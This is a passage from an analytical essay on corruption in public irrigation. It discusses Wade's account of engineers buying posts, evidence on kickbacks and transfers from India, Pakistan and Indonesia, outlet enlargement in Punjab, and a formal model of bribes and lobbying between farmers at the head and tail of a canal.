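In January 2026 Ajit Pawar, then deputy chief minister of Maharashtra, made a similar allegation in public. He said that the state government of the 1990s had inflated the cost of an irrigation project in Pune to raise party funds (ThePrint, *Cost of irrigation project was increased to raise party funds*, 2026). He also alleged that officials had received Rs 100 million in kickbacks (Mhamunkar, *Maharashtra Deputy CM Ajit Pawar Accuses BJP-Shiv Sena Of 1990s Irrigation Scam*, 2026). Pawar was campaigning in a local election against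 the parties he accused, which were his allies in the state government, and they asked why he had waited 25 years. His claim concerns a construction budget, not the sale of posts, so it supports only the part of Wade's account in which irrigation spending pays for politics.

### What happened to an engineer who refused

Suppose an honest engineer did get a canal division, perhaps because nobody else wanted it that year. A contractor submits a bill for work he has not finished, and the engineer refuses to pass it. The contractor complains to the legislator whose campaign he supported, the legislator speaks to the minister, and the minister soon moves the engineer back to a design office. His successor passes the bill, so the engineer's refusal does not improve the canal.

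The Hindu reported that a Congress party politician in Telangana alleged that an Assistant Engineer who questioned illegal billing on canal works had been transferred and threatened. He said four Executive Engineers had also been moved, which he took as a sign of pressure from contractors. Transfers are routine, however, and the article gives no independent evidence of why these officers were moved.

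An engineer's superiors expected money from him, farmers expected him to take it, and his subordinates stood to lose their share if he stopped the percentages. Wade thought the pressure on any one officer was very strong. Many engineers may have compromised by taking the customary cut and otherwise running the canal as well as they could. That would have been better for farmers at the tail than spreading rumours of a shortage, but it would still have left the percentages and the sale of posts in place.

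### Why removing the guilty changed little

If the government dismissed an Executive Engineer for taking bribes, the minister could sell the vacant post, and the new buyer would have to recover the price from the same farmers and contractors. If the dismissed engineer had already recovered what he paid, those farmers and contractors would end up paying for the post twice in quick succession.

Frequent dismissals could still have some effect by making the posts worth less. If engineers expected 12 months in a division rather than 18, a post with the average illegal income would be worth Rs 260,000 to a buyer instead of Rs 390,000. An occasional arrest would hardly change what they were willing to pay.

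The state had ways to catch corrupt officers. An officer's superiors wrote confidential reports on him, and a bad one could lead to an investigation by the department's vigilance cell or the state's anti-corruption bureau. But NIPFP explains that officers had strong legal safeguards, originally meant to protect their independence, and that the minister or the department's senior civil servant could easily derail a case. Wade remarked that a minister who had sold an engineer his post might be "a bit ambivalent" about letting the bureau investigate him.

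Investigations were more likely when powerful people were in conflict, for example when a minister quarrelled with a senior officer or a rival minister, or when a new government wanted to discredit the last one. An engineer could therefore learn from an arrest to stay on good terms with whoever was in power, rather than to refuse bribes.

Sukhtankar and Vaishnav, who reviewed anti-corruption policy in India much later, also concluded that fighting corruption depends mainly on whether the government is willing and able to punish corrupt officials and politicians. They were more hopeful about technology that bypasses officials, such as paying welfare benefits directly to recipients. Officials are harder to bypass with canal water, because somebody has to work the gates.

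### What Wade thought might help

Many engineers wanted to solve the problem by keeping politicians out of irrigation, but Wade thought economists and others were too ready to accept the engineers' view of political interference. He thought that in many cases farmers would face even worse extortion if they had no politician to turn to. A legislator could have an engineer transferred for refusing to pay, but also for cutting off a village's water.

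It was also hard to reward engineers for running canals well, because they were civil servants and the government could not change pay and promotion rules for one department without upsetting parity with the others. This was partly why Wade turned instead to professional training and to the small reservoirs described earlier, which would leave engineers with less to sell.

Neither would reduce politicians' need for money, so Wade also wanted to limit the cost of elections. Most proposals for electoral reform in India had been based on the argument that the country could not afford such expensive campaigns. He thought reformers underestimated how far the search for campaign money had spread into the work of government. He doubted that electoral reform would work on its own and hoped for mass parties strong enough to insist that officials do their jobs, but he did not say where such parties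 would come from.

Later reformers tried to limit transfers directly through a draft public services bill, which would have stopped politicians from moving officials before the end of a minimum term. *Traveling Agents* (Iyer and Mani, 2012) reports that in the first consultations, eleven states agreed to a two-year minimum for the officers in charge of districts and ten refused outright.

A guaranteed term would make it safer for an engineer to refuse a contractor's bill, but it would also make the post more valuable to a corrupt buyer. At the average rate, three guaranteed years would bring an Executive Engineer Rs 780,000, twice what he could expect from 18 months. The minister could charge more for the post unless he also lost the power to choose who got it.

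Written rules on postings could help with that. Under the 2014 transfer policy of the West Bengal Irrigation and Waterways Department, it is desirable for engineers with a degree to serve at least one term in design, planning or monitoring. A posting to the design office is less useful as a punishment if every engineer takes a turn there. But "desirable" allows many exceptions, and an engineer with the right connections might still avoid his turn.

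### Do politicians really use transfers for control?

Wade's informants could describe what they and their colleagues had paid, but not how often politicians across India transferred officials. Iyer and Mani studied this using the career records of 2,802 members of the Indian Administrative Service from 1980 to 2004. The Service is a small corps of administrators who fill the most senior government posts, including those in charge of districts. State politicians cannot dismiss or demote them, but can transfer them within the state.

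The officers had all entered through a national examination and served across 19 major states. Iyer and Mani tested whether officers were more likely to start a new post in years when their state got a new chief minister. They compared each officer with the same officer in other years, so lasting differences between officers could not explain the result. They also allowed for nationwide changes from year to year.

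On average, an officer had a 53 per cent chance of a transfer in any given year and stayed in a post for 16 months, though the official recommendation was three to five years. A new chief minister raised the chance of a transfer by about 5 percentage points.

Most of the extra moves came in the new chief minister's first four months, and most did not involve a promotion. The increase was nearly as large when the chief minister changed without an election, which officials could not easily have planned for. The moves therefore look like political decisions rather than a routine reshuffle that happened to fall in the same year. The increase was 7.6 points when a new party took power and 3.7 points when the same party stayed in office under a new leader, but the difference was not statistically significant.

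Politicians also seemed to favour officers they expected to be loyal. In Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand in the 1990s, officers were nearly 7 percentage points more likely to hold an important post if they belonged to the caste that formed the base of the chief minister's party. Irrigation was one of the departments that officers told Iyer and Mani they considered important.

Ability gave some protection. A new chief minister's arrival raised the chance of a transfer by 2.2 points less for officers who had ranked in the top 20 of their intake. Iyer and Mani explain this with a simple model, in which a politician fills important posts by comparing

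$$\text{an officer's value to the politician} = s \times y$$

where $y$ is what the officer gets done and $s$ is the share of it that the politician can control. Suppose a loyal officer would build 10 schools, all where the politician wants them. A more skilled officer would build 15, but would put them where children most need them. If 60 per cent of those places also suit the politician, the skilled officer is worth only nine schools to him and the loyal one gets the post. If 80 per cent suit him, the skilled officer is worth 12 and keeps it.

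Iyer and Mani point out that $s$ could also represent the share of public money that an official passes on to the politician. On that reading, an engineer who passes on nothing is worth nothing to the minister, however well he runs the canal. Wade's honest engineer would be safe only if a reliable water supply brought the minister enough votes to make up for the lost money.

### Frequent transfers are not proof of sales

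The records contain no prices, so they cannot show that anyone paid for a post. A newly elected chief minister may have good reasons to want different people in charge of important programmes. Officials in India also moved often long before politicians needed money for modern election campaigns. Iyer and Mani cite a finding that two-thirds of district officers in 1936, under British rule, had been in their posts for less than a year. The reasons given at the time included home leave, illness, riots and the creation of new provinces.

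Administrative Service officers also differ from irrigation engineers. They belong to an elite corps with constitutional protection, and the study assumes that they mainly want prestigious work, whereas Wade's engineers wanted lucrative posts. Evidence that politicians use transfers to control even these officers makes it more believable that they did the same to engineers, but it is little help in estimating how many canal posts were for sale.

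*Bartering Bureaucrats* (Helms, Pandya and Sekhri, 2022) provides more direct evidence about the money. India removed many restrictions on foreign investment in 2005, which gave politicians in some districts more opportunities to extract payments from companies. In those districts, turnover among senior officials rose, but only among officers promoted from the state civil services, whose careers depended more on state politicians. The personal wealth of local state legislators also grew, but only if their party belonged to the ruling coalition and the district had a high share of these officers. This fits Wade's account well. However, the paper is a preliminary draft, and its evidence is still indirect because a legislator's growing wealth does not show who paid him or what for.

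It is also unclear how much harm the transfers did. Iyer and Mani (2007), in an earlier version of *Traveling Agents*, found no robust evidence that politically driven transfers worsened infrastructure projects, immunisation or poverty reduction at the district level. They suggest that chief ministers mostly replaced district officers where the local legislators belonged to another party, because elsewhere they could already get their way through allied legislators. Results in the two kinds of district might then be similar.

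This counts against the idea that transferring an official does obvious damage by itself. It is weaker evidence against Wade's argument, because the threat of a transfer can change what an official does even if no one carries it out. An engineer who pays the minister and passes the contractors' bills may stay in one place for years, and a comparison of high and low transfer rates would count his division as one with little political interference. The study also did not measure how much water reached the end of a canal.

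## Was this one department or a common pattern?

Wade made three claims, any of which could be true without the others: engineers took a cut of contracts, they sold water to farmers, and they bought their posts from politicians and senior officers. A department whose engineers take a cut of every contract might still share out the water fairly. Evidence from other parts of India, and from Pakistan and Indonesia, strongly supports the claim about contracts. There is less evidence on the sale of posts, though most of it agrees with Wade. There is little evidence on the sale of water outside the area he studied, although that claim would most directly explain water shortages at the tail end.

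Few researchers have tried to repeat Wade's work. Suhardiman and Mollinga (2016), in *Institutionalised corruption in Indonesian irrigation*, found very few studies of similar quality from the next 30 years. They also point out that a prominent 1986 paper on public irrigation, by Repetto, had little evidence beyond Wade's work and some material on the United States. Several reports that repeat the same claim may therefore all rely on evidence from one small area of South India.

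### Contracts

Two of the Indian sources on contracts predate Wade's paper, so they could not have drawn on it. The Santhanam Committee's range of 7 to 11 per cent came from the Public Works Departments, from which the irrigation departments grew. Many witnesses also told the committee that officials took a regular percentage on all government contracts for construction, purchases and sales, and shared it in agreed proportions. If they were right, the custom Wade found on canals was already common across much of the government in 1964.

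Pant's 1979 study of the Kosi canals in Bihar, in northern India, reported a much larger cut. Contractors normally gave about 30 per cent of the bill to Supervisors and the engineers above them, and another 10 per cent to office staff. The contractors kept 10 to 20 per cent as profit, which left 40 to 50 per cent for the works.

These figures all come from what people told a researcher or a committee. Shahid (2018), in *Measuring Corruption in Public Works Projects*, had better evidence, because 28 contractors in Pakistan's Punjab showed him the books in which they recorded bribes. They recorded bribes, as they did wages and materials, to know what each job had cost. Officials and politicians together took about 15 per cent of the budget when the engineer in charge had in effect chosen the contractor, and about 10 per cent when firms had really competed. Only about a third of the contracts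 were competitive. The rates hardly changed between 2007 and 2017.

The contractors worked for the Public Health Engineering Department, which builds water supply systems, so Shahid's rates may not apply to canals. They do show that regular percentages appear in contractors' accounts as well as in gossip. The department's own share on competitive contracts was 8.5 per cent, the same as the customary rate Wade reported, though this is probably a coincidence.

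### The Maharashtra allegations

The biggest accusations about irrigation contracts in India are among the hardest to assess. In 2012 an official survey of Maharashtra's economy showed that the state had spent nearly Rs 700 billion on irrigation over a decade, while its irrigation potential had grown by only 0.1 per cent. Vijay Pandhare, a chief engineer, alleged that politicians and contractors had pocketed more than half of the money spent between 1999 and 2009. The state government replied that the 0.1 per cent covered only irrigation from wells, and that total potential had grown by 28 per cent.

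Pandhare and others accused Ajit Pawar, the former irrigation minister. Outlook Business' *Ajit Pawar's Death Revives Memories of Maharashtra's ₹70,000-Cr Irrigation Scam* (2026) describes an allegation that he approved 38 projects without the required clearance. Pawar denied wrongdoing. He resigned as deputy chief minister but returned within three months. In December 2019 the state's Anti-Corruption Bureau told the Bombay High Court that he had no direct involvement. In January 2026, the month he died in a plane crash, Pawar accused an earlier government of inflating a project's cost.

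In 2014 an anonymous contractor gave an account much closer to Wade's. In a letter to the state government, he alleged that bidders paid more than 22 per cent of a tender's value to win it, with shares for everyone from the tender clerk to the Chief Engineer and the local legislator. He said the officers who cleared the bills then wanted about another 10 per cent, and that nobody involved felt they were doing anything odd.

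The bureau claimed to have found evidence of collusion in projects in the Vidarbha region, including cartels among bidders and inflated costs, according to The Hitavada's *262 tenders issued by VIDC under ACB scanner*. The engineers and accounts officers it questioned said they were innocent, and the contractors said they had won the work through tenders. NDTV reported that the bureau filed a charge sheet of about 6,550 pages against five former officials and a contractor over one canal of the Gosikhurd project.

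The prosecutions have gone badly. After earlier rulings in favour of five officials, the High Court discharged a construction company's general manager because there was not enough material against him (Free Press Journal, *Irrigation scam after five public servants HC now discharges another accused*). In July 2024 it threw out eight criminal cases against retired irrigation officials (Fartode, *High Court quashes 8 FIRs against retd govt officials in Irrigation Scam*, 2024). Two of the engineers named in the long charge sheet were among the petitioners. In June 2026 the bureau registered a new case against seven people over Gosikhurd, this time alleging forged certificates (Pudhari News, *Chandrapur Scam*, 2026). No court has ruled on that allegation.

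The Maharashtra affair is therefore weaker evidence of kickbacks than its size suggests. The High Court's decisions do not prove the tenders were honest, but the accusations are not findings either. The timing also fits Wade's and NIPFP's accounts of investigations following politics. The bureau opened its inquiries after Pawar's opponents took power in 2014, and cleared him soon after a coalition that included his party took over.

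### Tribute in Indonesia

Suhardiman and Mollinga provide the closest parallel to Wade's study. Between September 2003 and February 2005, Suhardiman interviewed 100 people, including 61 officials of Indonesia's national irrigation agency. The rest were officials in other ministries, politicians, academics and members of civil society groups. All 100 said the agency had a system of illegal payments called *upeti*, an old word for the tribute that followers paid to a king. All 61 irrigation officials said they had taken part, by handing out the money or benefiting from it.

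The money came from construction and repair projects, many funded by foreign donors. The head of each project controlled its funds and by custom sent fixed shares to people above and below him, whether or not they had worked on the project. The table follows a budget of 100 through the ranks. The provincial office usually received 10 to 15 per cent of what was left when the money reached it, and the table uses 15 per cent.

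| Recipient | Share of the budget |
|---|---:|
| Project head | 10 |
| Senior officials in the ministry | 20 |
| Provincial irrigation office | 10.5 |
| District irrigation office | 5.95 |
| Left for the contractor | 53.55 |

Officials took about 46 per cent in all, slightly more than on the Kosi canals and near the top of Wade's range. The shares were negotiable. A contractor might agree to pass 20 per cent to senior officials if the project head ignored the padding in his proposal, but only 10 per cent if the proposal had to be strict.

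Because budgets were often padded, a project could lose nearly half its money and still produce a sound canal, though at an absurd price. Wade's contractors had found it safer to skimp on the work. In Indonesia, inflating the price was much less risky because the project head also negotiated with the government's auditors over their share of the money. One senior official said the agency had paid for his holiday in Europe with his wife after he redesigned a dam to cost far less than its budget.

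Project heads kept two sets of accounts, one for the official budget and a private one for the payments. Provincial and district officials showed Suhardiman the private books, but she never saw any at the national level. Officials at different levels also gave consistent descriptions of how the payments were shared. Her evidence on contracts is therefore stronger than Wade's interviews.

### How officials justified it

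Irrigation officials in Indonesia usually thought of these payments as tokens of appreciation rather than bribes, and felt that each person was entitled to a fair share for his rank. The agency kept part of the money in reserve and used it to help staff, even those who had never handled a contract, with medical bills, their children's education and weddings.

The same fund enforced the agency's unwritten rules, since it would not cover the medical costs of staff who broke them. Several officials said that anyone who refused to take part could not advance and was "no longer part of the agency". Wade's engineers risked a transfer to a design office if they refused to pay, while the Indonesian officials could also lose their colleagues' help when they most needed it.

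Suhardiman and Mollinga conclude that culture and social ties explain the payments better than individual self-interest does, and that higher salaries alone would not end them. They are probably right about salaries, because a well-paid official would still need to deliver money to be promoted. But their evidence weakens the self-interest explanation less than they suggest. An official who knows that his promotion and help with his hospital bills depend on taking part has good selfish reasons to do so, even if he also regards it as a duty.

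### After Soeharto

President Soeharto's government had built the system into the administration, and his fall in 1998, after 32 years in power, was followed by a fairly good test of whether the payments depended on him. In 1999 President Abdurrachman Wahid's government abolished the Ministry of Public Works, which included the irrigation agency, and put an environmentalist in charge of its replacement. The network of senior officials who had managed the payments stopped working for a while. Under the next president, a senior official from the old ministry became minister and later restored the ministry's old name, and the network recovered.

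In November 2003 the minister told his officials in a speech that they no longer had to pay *upeti* to their superiors. A mid-ranking official told Suhardiman that the minister could forbid the payments but could not stop them while promotion depended on them.

The main change was who received the money at the top. Under Soeharto, it had supported one ruling party, Golkar, and the president's allies. After Indonesians first elected their president directly in 2004, ministers came from a coalition of parties, and money from the ministries supported several parties. For this later period, Suhardiman and Mollinga rely mostly on press reports and other people's research, because their interviews ended in February 2005. The interviews do establish that the payments continued for more than six years after Soeharto's rule ended, despite the abolition of the ministry and an official ban.

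There was also some opposition inside the agency. In 1998 a group of mid-career officials joined academics, civil society groups and people from other ministries to push for irrigation reform, with World Bank support. One official wanted the agency to build less and concentrate on delivering water more equally, which would give farmers some say and leave less project money to divide.

### Posts

Indonesian officials also paid for good posts. Staff who wanted to become project heads gave their supervisors money, luxury goods and favours, and the supervisors chose people they expected to keep providing them. Officials in other ministries joked that a project head was a cash machine. Wade described something closer to an auction of posts, whereas an Indonesian candidate seems to have needed a patron and often the right party connections. In both systems, an engineer who didn't intend to pass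 anything on to superiors had little chance of a good post.

Wade mentions an inquiry in another southern Indian state that found a similar trade in irrigation posts. Pant wrote that transfers to favoured places, or from design into works units, involved "transactions of huge amounts of money", but he did not elaborate. Suhardiman and Mollinga say that de Zwart's 1992 dissertation on the manipulation of officials' transfers confirmed Wade's analysis in another region of India and another part of government.

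None of these sources gives a list of prices as detailed as Wade's. We can reasonably conclude that irrigation posts were for sale in several places, but not that most departments sold them or that the prices were similar. Shahid's figures suggest that politicians can collect bribes without selling posts. Politicians who sponsored a project received about 3 per cent of its budget in bribes when there was no competition, and 1.5 per cent when there was.

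### What recent prosecutions add

Courts and anti-corruption agencies have dealt with irrigation officials in several places in 2026, but these cases are about contracts, permits, assets and land.

Rediff's *Haryana Irrigation Officials Sentenced in Corruption Case* (2026) reported that a court in Haryana, in northern India, convicted an Executive Engineer and a computer operator over a bribe of Rs 5,000 for a contractor's licence and sentenced them in March 2026 to four years in prison. The case had taken more than three years.

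The evidence from Telangana is only an allegation so far. Anti-corruption officers there arrested an Executive Engineer and an Assistant Engineer in July 2026 for allegedly taking Rs 60,000 to approve a poultry farm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Two Irrigation Engineers Caught by ACB in Adilabad* (2026).

Pakistan's case is at the inquiry stage. In September 2026 the National Accountability Bureau, the country's anti-corruption agency, opened two investigations into senior officials of the Sindh Irrigation Department and other influential people. *Irrigation dept hit by mega corruption scandal* (Jhandeer, 2026) lists allegations including embezzlement and wealth beyond the officials' known income. Investigators have also identified nearly 85,000 acres of the department's land as part of a corruption inquiry. Jhandeer does not mention the sale of canal water.

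Cases like these show that a kind of bribery happens, but not how common it is. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many contracts, licences and postings went through without a bribe, or with one that nobody reported. A rise in arrests could mean more corruption or a more active anti-corruption bureau.

Prosecutions are also likely to miss the sale of water and posts. A man asked for a bribe to get a contractor's licence knows who asked and how much, and he can go to the police before he pays, but a tail-end farmer may not know whether his neighbours upstream paid anyone. When an engineer buys a post, both sides have committed a crime, and the seller may have influence over any investigation. The lack of such cases is therefore only weak evidence that the sales are rare.

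### Water

Outside Wade's area, the most direct support for the sale of water is a passing remark in a World Bank review of Indian irrigation. Rajya Sabha's *Irrigation system in India* (1991), a written answer from the upper house of India's parliament, gives a minister's summary of the remark. According to the minister, the review contrasted the modest pay of state irrigation staff with what they could make by colluding with contractors or illicitly collecting money from farmers for "water distribution favours".

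The member who asked the question had said that the World Bank considered widespread corruption the root cause of India's poor irrigation. The minister's milder summary listed the main causes as poor planning, financial management, water management and maintenance. The minister also did not say what evidence the World Bank had about farmers' payments. Some of that evidence may have come from Wade, who had worked at the Bank.

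In Indonesia, the payments that Suhardiman and Mollinga describe came from project budgets, not from farmers. Even in Wade's own region, Mollinga's visits from 1991 onwards suggested that money from selling water had declined, making money from works relatively more important. He thinks one reason may be that the department had fewer staff on the canals and less authority over them, so engineers could not easily charge farmers for opening gates that the farmers already opened themselves.

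Some recent shortages at the tail look more like this. In June 2026 officials in Madhya Pradesh, in central India, inspected fields near the village of Choli, where farmers were carrying water from wells in buckets to save their cotton. The officials found that influential farmers had made illegal connections that kept water from the tail, according to Free Press Journal's *Farmers Irrigate Their Fields Using Buckets And Plastic Cans In Mandleshwar* (2026). This is an official finding of water theft, but not of bribery. The officials warned the offenders and started supplying water in turns, but farmers said they still didn't have enough for their crops.

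A November 2026 complaint of water theft in Tamil Nadu is still only an allegation. Water released from a dam in Tiruppur district took nearly 70 hours to reach the tail instead of the usual 24, and farmers suspected hidden pipelines and unauthorised connections. Prokerala's *TN* (2026) reports that they were promised 141 cubic feet a second in their branch canal, but the flow recorded there on the Saturday was 122, or about 87 per cent. A single day's reading is weak evidence. If it was taken where water enters the branch, theft further along could not explain the gap, and either water went missing upstream or the department released less than it had promised. Officials said they were taking corrective measures and had stepped up surveillance against theft.

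## How much do tail-end farmers lose to political influence?

A tail-end farmer may never find out who paid for extra water upstream, but in Pakistan's Punjab farmers usually get it by enlarging their canal outlets, which anyone can measure when the canal is dry. Rinaudo (2002), in *Corruption and allocation of water*, used measurements of some 420 outlets in southern Punjab to find out which farmers were getting extra water this way. Hanan Jacoby and Ghazala Mansuri, two World Bank economists, later compared flows and land prices along 448 channels to see whether the tail does worse where the head has more powerful landowners.

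The evidence suggests that tail-end farmers lose water to political influence. But they also get less water than head-end farmers on channels where the two groups have about equal influence, so influence explains only part of their loss.

### Enlarged outlets in Chishtian

Rinaudo worked in the Chishtian area, which gets less than 200 millimetres of rain a year, too little to grow crops without irrigation. In January 1996, just after the canals had closed for maintenance, researchers measured the outlets and compared them with the official dimensions in the local engineer's books. Azam and Rinaudo (2004), in *Encroached Entitlements*, counted an outlet as deliberately enlarged if any dimension exceeded the official figure by more than two centimetres, because farmers and junior officials considered smaller differences normal building errors. By this test, 95 of the 423 outlets, about 22 per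 cent, had been deliberately enlarged.

Farmers and officials usually bargained during the January closure, while the department's workers were supposedly repairing the outlets. The workers could leave out a few bricks or remove them just before the canal reopened. Of the 95 enlarged outlets, 62 had an irregular shape. Officials could keep tail-end farmers away by hiding the date of the repairs or by sending a second team to work on the tail at the same time. Once the canal was full, nobody could inspect the opening because it was under water.

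Farmers who share an outlet take its water in fixed turns, a system called *warabandi* that dates from British rule. A larger outlet therefore gives everyone in the group more water.

The table shows how the groups with enlarged outlets differed from the rest.

| Share of outlets serving | Enlarged outlets | Unchanged outlets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Land of a powerful landlord family | 68% | 47% |
| Only farmers of local origin | 58% | 43% |
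| Refugees who came after 1947 | 41% | 52.5% |
| Land of a politician or top official | 22% | 25% |

Nine landlord families dominated the area, some with thousands of hectares. The percentages imply that about 30 per cent of the outlets serving their land were enlarged, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Rinaudo also found that corruption involved the lower ranks of rural society as well as powerful farmers. This fits the table, since about a third of the enlarged outlets served no landlord family's land. Where an enlarged outlet did serve a landlord's land, his poorer neighbours on that outlet got extra water too.

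The landlord families still made a difference when Azam and Rinaudo allowed for each outlet's water rights, its distance from the head and the type of farmers it served. Groups with many larger cultivators or a small official ration per hectare were also more likely to have an enlarged outlet. However, most of what decided whether a particular group enlarged its outlet remains unexplained. Their statistical model classified 78.5 per cent of outlets correctly, compared with 77.5 per cent for guessing that every outlet was unchanged.

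Whether land belonged to a politician or top official made no detectable difference. Azam and Rinaudo take this as support for their theory that lobbying by farmers at the two ends of the canal cancels out and is wasted effort. The support is weak because all nine landlord families had members in politics, so the landlord variable may already capture most of the area's political influence, leaving little for the variable for politicians and officials to measure. Azam and Rinaudo also accept that their political measures may be poor.

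### Large gains for a few and small losses for many

In an earlier study that Azam and Rinaudo summarise, Rinaudo, Strosser and Thoyer estimated what the extra water was worth. They ran a hydraulic simulation of one Chishtian canal with the outlets' actual dimensions, then again with every outlet at its official size. Farmers at nine outlets gained water worth an average of 55 dollars per hectare per year, and as much as 243 dollars at one of them. Farmers at 40 outlets downstream lost an average of 7 dollars per hectare per year, with a maximum of 23.

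Farmers and junior officials said in interviews that a group paid between 140 and 430 dollars a year in bribes for its outlet. The bribes averaged about 1.40 dollars a hectare, or one-fortieth of the gain.

According to Azam and Rinaudo, tail-end farmers did not pay farmers at the head to leave the outlets alone because they could not have checked or enforced the deal. They could not see the outlets upstream, so farmers at the head could have taken the money, enlarged their outlet anyway and blamed the shortage on a low river. No court would have enforced a contract over stolen water either. Azam and Rinaudo suggest putting gauges at regular intervals along the canal, marked with the normal water level, so that farmers walking up from the tail could see where the level drops. Some canals once had gauges at the head, but officials let them fall apart.

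Tail-end farmers could still protest, and in Chishtian they marched and demonstrated in the town, while richer farmers upstream used quieter methods. Rinaudo, Strosser and Thoyer noticed that officials allowed the enlargements only temporarily and renegotiated them from time to time. They thought officials were keeping tail-end farmers' anger just below the level that would get the officials removed from their posts.

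### Why the official limits the bribe

*Enforcement for sale* (Jacoby and Mansuri, 2020) centres on this calculation, and their 2017 draft, *Misgoverning the Commons*, sets out the full model. In the model, farmers at the head outlets take all the water they can use, leaving none for the tail, and the farmers at each of these outlets bribe the local official to ignore this. Farmers at both ends then lobby his superiors. If the head farmers win, the theft continues and the official keeps his post. If the tail farmers win, his superiors transfer him and enforce the legal shares, at least for a while.

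The official would like to charge as much as possible, but a higher bribe gives farmers at the head less reason to fight to keep him. If he took their whole gain, they would not care whether he stayed.

Suppose there are $H$ outlets at the head and $T$ at the tail. A lawful share of water is worth $s$ to an outlet, theft is worth an extra $d$ to each head outlet, and the bribe is $b$. The head-end farmers together stand to gain $H(d-b)$ from keeping the official, and the tail-end farmers stand to lose $Ts$. If the two sides spend $e_H$ and $e_T$ on lobbying, the chance that theft survives is

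$$P = \frac{k\,e_H}{k\,e_H + e_T}$$

where $k$ is the head's relative influence. When $k$ is 4, a rupee of lobbying by the head counts for as much as four rupees by the tail.

Each side spends until one more rupee of lobbying would bring it only one more rupee of expected benefit. For the head and the tail respectively, this gives

$$\frac{k\,e_T}{(k\,e_H+e_T)^2}\,H(d-b)=1 \qquad \frac{k\,e_H}{(k\,e_H+e_T)^2}\,Ts=1$$

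Dividing one equation by the other shows that the two sides spend in proportion to what they have at stake, so $e_T/e_H = Ts/H(d-b)$. Putting this back into the formula for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{d-b}{d-b+r} \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{Ts}{kH}$$

Here $r$ is the amount tail-end farmers could lose for each outlet at the head, scaled down by the head-end farmers' influence. The probability that theft continues falls as the bribe $b$ rises, and reaches zero when $b$ equals $d$.

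The official collects $Hb$ if he keeps his post and nothing if he loses it, so he chooses the bribe that maximises $P \times Hb$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(d-b)^2 + 2r(d-b) = rd$, and the solution is

$$b = r + d - \sqrt{r(r+d)}$$

At that bribe, the chance that theft survives simplifies to $1-\sqrt{r/(r+d)}$.

### The model on ten outlets

The earlier canal has ten outlets, each entitled to one unit of water. Suppose extra water is worth $2-w$ per unit to an outlet that already has $w$ units. The first unit is then worth 1.5, the second is worth 0.5, and anything beyond that is worthless. As before, the first five outlets take two units each if nobody stops them. So $s$ is 1.5, $d$ is 0.5, and $r$ is 1.5 divided by the head's relative influence.

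With equal influence, the official could consider these bribes:

| Bribe per head outlet | Chance that theft survives | Official's expected income |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.179 |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The official does best with a bribe of 0.27. Raising it to 0.40 would bring in more from each outlet, but it would halve his chance of keeping the post.

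The next table shows what happens when head farmers have four times as much influence as tail farmers. Land value here is the expected value of the water minus any bribe. If everyone kept to the legal shares, land at every outlet would be worth 1.5.

| | Equal influence | Head has four times the influence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bribe per head outlet | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Chance that theft survives | 0.13 | 0.35 |
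| Expected water at a head outlet | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| Expected water at a tail outlet | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Land value at a head outlet | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Land value at a tail outlet | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| Expected loss of crops along the canal | 0.67 | 1.73 |
| Total spent on lobbying | 1.00 | 1.92 |

When farmers at the head of the canal have more political influence, the official can charge them a larger bribe, because they can defend him effectively even when they have less to gain. The larger bribe weakens their lobbying slightly, but their added influence outweighs this. Theft therefore becomes more likely, and the gaps in water and land value between the head and the tail both widen.

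Farmland at the head is worth only slightly more than it would be on a canal without corruption, even before subtracting the cost of lobbying, while land at the tail loses up to a third of its value. Much of this gap arises because a second unit of water at the head produces far less than a first unit at the tail. In this example, the two sides together also spend more on lobbying than the lost crops are worth.

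### Where the model departs from the canals

According to the formula, the official always takes more than half of the head's gain from theft. In Chishtian, the bribe averaged one-fortieth of that gain. Interviews about bribes are not very reliable, but they are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 20. Farmers there probably had more bargaining power than they have in the model. Azam and Rinaudo's version allows for this, since the bribe can be as low as the amount that just compensates the official for the risk of punishment.

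The model also makes the tail a strong opponent. With equal influence, theft persists only 13 per cent of the time, because each tail outlet stands to lose its whole supply and each head outlet would keep only 0.23 after the bribe. But on the simulated canal the losses were spread thinly, and a farmer losing 7 dollars a hectare may well leave the protesting to his neighbours. Jacoby and Mansuri leave this problem out, except to say that a side's influence partly reflects how well it can organise.

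In Wade's account, an official's superiors had often sold him his post, so complaints from tail-end farmers could threaten the superiors' income as well as his. A department like that would favour farmers at the head of almost every canal, whoever owned the land.

The model can still help decide what to measure, because its main predictions are about the direction of effects rather than their size. Tail-end farmers should get less water, and their land should be worth less, where head-end farmers have more relative influence. Only relative influence should matter, so doubling the influence of head-end farmers should have the same effect as halving that of tail-end farmers.

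### Measuring influence on 448 channels

To test these predictions, Jacoby and Mansuri used a 2016 World Bank survey of 3,923 outlets and about 220,000 irrigators in Punjab. The survey left out the third of the system that the province had started handing over to farmer organisations. *Decentralizing corruption* (Jacoby, Mansuri and Fatima, 2021) covers that third separately. The survey included up to four outlets on the upper 40 per cent of each channel and every outlet on the lowest 20 per cent. Canal *patwaris*, the department's record-keepers, reported how much land each farmer owned, what land was worth, and whether he or his close family had held an influential position.

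Jacoby and Mansuri combined the landholdings of brothers, because brothers usually inherit their father's land and often manage it together. They measured each end's influence by the size of its families' holdings. In some estimates they used the average holding, and in others the holding that only 2 per cent of families exceeded.

Jacoby and Mansuri also gave extra weight to families that held office. In one version, a family without an office counts for the number of acres it owns, and one with an office counts for its acres raised to the power of 1.545. An office-holding family with 40 acres counts for about 300, and one with two acres counts for about three. This seems sensible, because an official with little land has little reason to fight over water. However, they chose the exponent that best fitted the land prices.

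Families holding such positions made up only 0.78 per cent of the total, even with police and soldiers included, and 40 per cent of the channels had none at either end.

For water, they compared the delivery performance ratio at the head and tail of each channel in the summer seasons from 2011 to 2014. This removes the effect of anything that affects both ends equally, such as a low river or a badly run division. They also allowed for the number of outlets and the channel's type, position on the larger canal and administrative division.

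### How much more the head gets

Land at a head outlet was worth about 11 per cent more per acre than land at a tail outlet on the same channel, although the two were typically little more than 10 kilometres apart. The tail also received less water, but how much less depends on the averaging method.

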